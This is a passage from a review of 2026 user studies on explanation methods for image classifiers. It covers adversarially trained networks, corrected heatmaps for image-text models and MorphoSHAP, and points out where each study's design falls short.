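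Ratings also depend on whether people can compare explanations, as Paraschou and colleagues found with their paragraph and chart. In Kares and colleagues' experiment, each participant saw only one of three very different-looking kinds of map, which may be why the three kinds received almost equal ratings.

### How researchers test new methods in 2026

Developers of new methods still rely heavily on ratings and side-by-side comparisons. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) changed how a network learns rather than the attribution method. They used adversarial training, which shows the network slightly altered images designed to fool it, and added a step that smooths the network's feature maps. Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision then rated gradient maps from three versions of the network. Agreement with the statement "Based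 on this explanation, I trust the model's classification" averaged 2.02 out of 5 for the ordinary network and 3.14 for the new one. In a side-by-side test, 58 per cent of the students found the new network's maps the most comprehensible.

However, the new networks were less accurate on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, one of the two image collections the students saw examples from, accuracy fell from 90.9 to 80.8 per cent. Resistance to deliberate attacks rose from 4.8 to 53.9 per cent. That could be a good reason to trust a network, but students who saw only heatmaps couldn't have known about it. They trusted the classifications more because the maps looked cleaner, and Bhusal and colleagues didn't test whether the students could tell which classifications were right.

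In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) gave 200 participants a task with right and wrong answers. They study models that match images to text, where a heatmap for "sheep" may highlight a dog because the model represents the two words similarly. Their method removes the part of a word's representation that it shares with other concepts. Participants saw a heatmap and said whether the model was focusing on one of two objects in the picture or on neither. Participants did significantly better with the corrected maps.

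This shows that viewers can tell which word a map is for, much as Xie and colleagues' participants could match contrastive maps to labels. But for each picture in the user study, the researchers gave the method three concepts: the two objects present and one that was absent. The method wouldn't have such alternatives if a user entered a word without saying what else it might be confused with. The task also doesn't test whether people would notice a wrong prediction.

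*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) divides an image into shapes instead of pixels or superpixels and calculates a Shapley value for each. Every shape has a size and a geometric type, so the method can also produce verbal explanations, for example that a large elongated structure supports the prediction. In the user study, 43 people saw a heatmap and the part of the photograph that a method had ranked highest, and had to name the object. They were right 89.7 per cent of the time with MorphoSHAP and 91.7 per cent with Grad-CAM. When they then saw the whole photograph with its correct label and four heatmaps, they chose MorphoSHAP as the best explanation 60.1 per cent of the time.

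Prabhakaran and colleagues call the naming task forward simulation, which normally means predicting a model's output, but the right answer was the object's true class. A map that faithfully showed a network relying on the snow behind a husky would therefore do badly, because participants would have to name the dog from a picture of snow. A method that always cut out the whole object would do very well, whatever the network had relied on. Participants also never saw the verbal descriptions, which might have answered the common complaint that heatmaps show where the evidence is but not what it is. To test simulatability, the researchers could have shown people the explanations, including the descriptions, and then asked them to predict the network's labels for new photographs, half of them misclassified.
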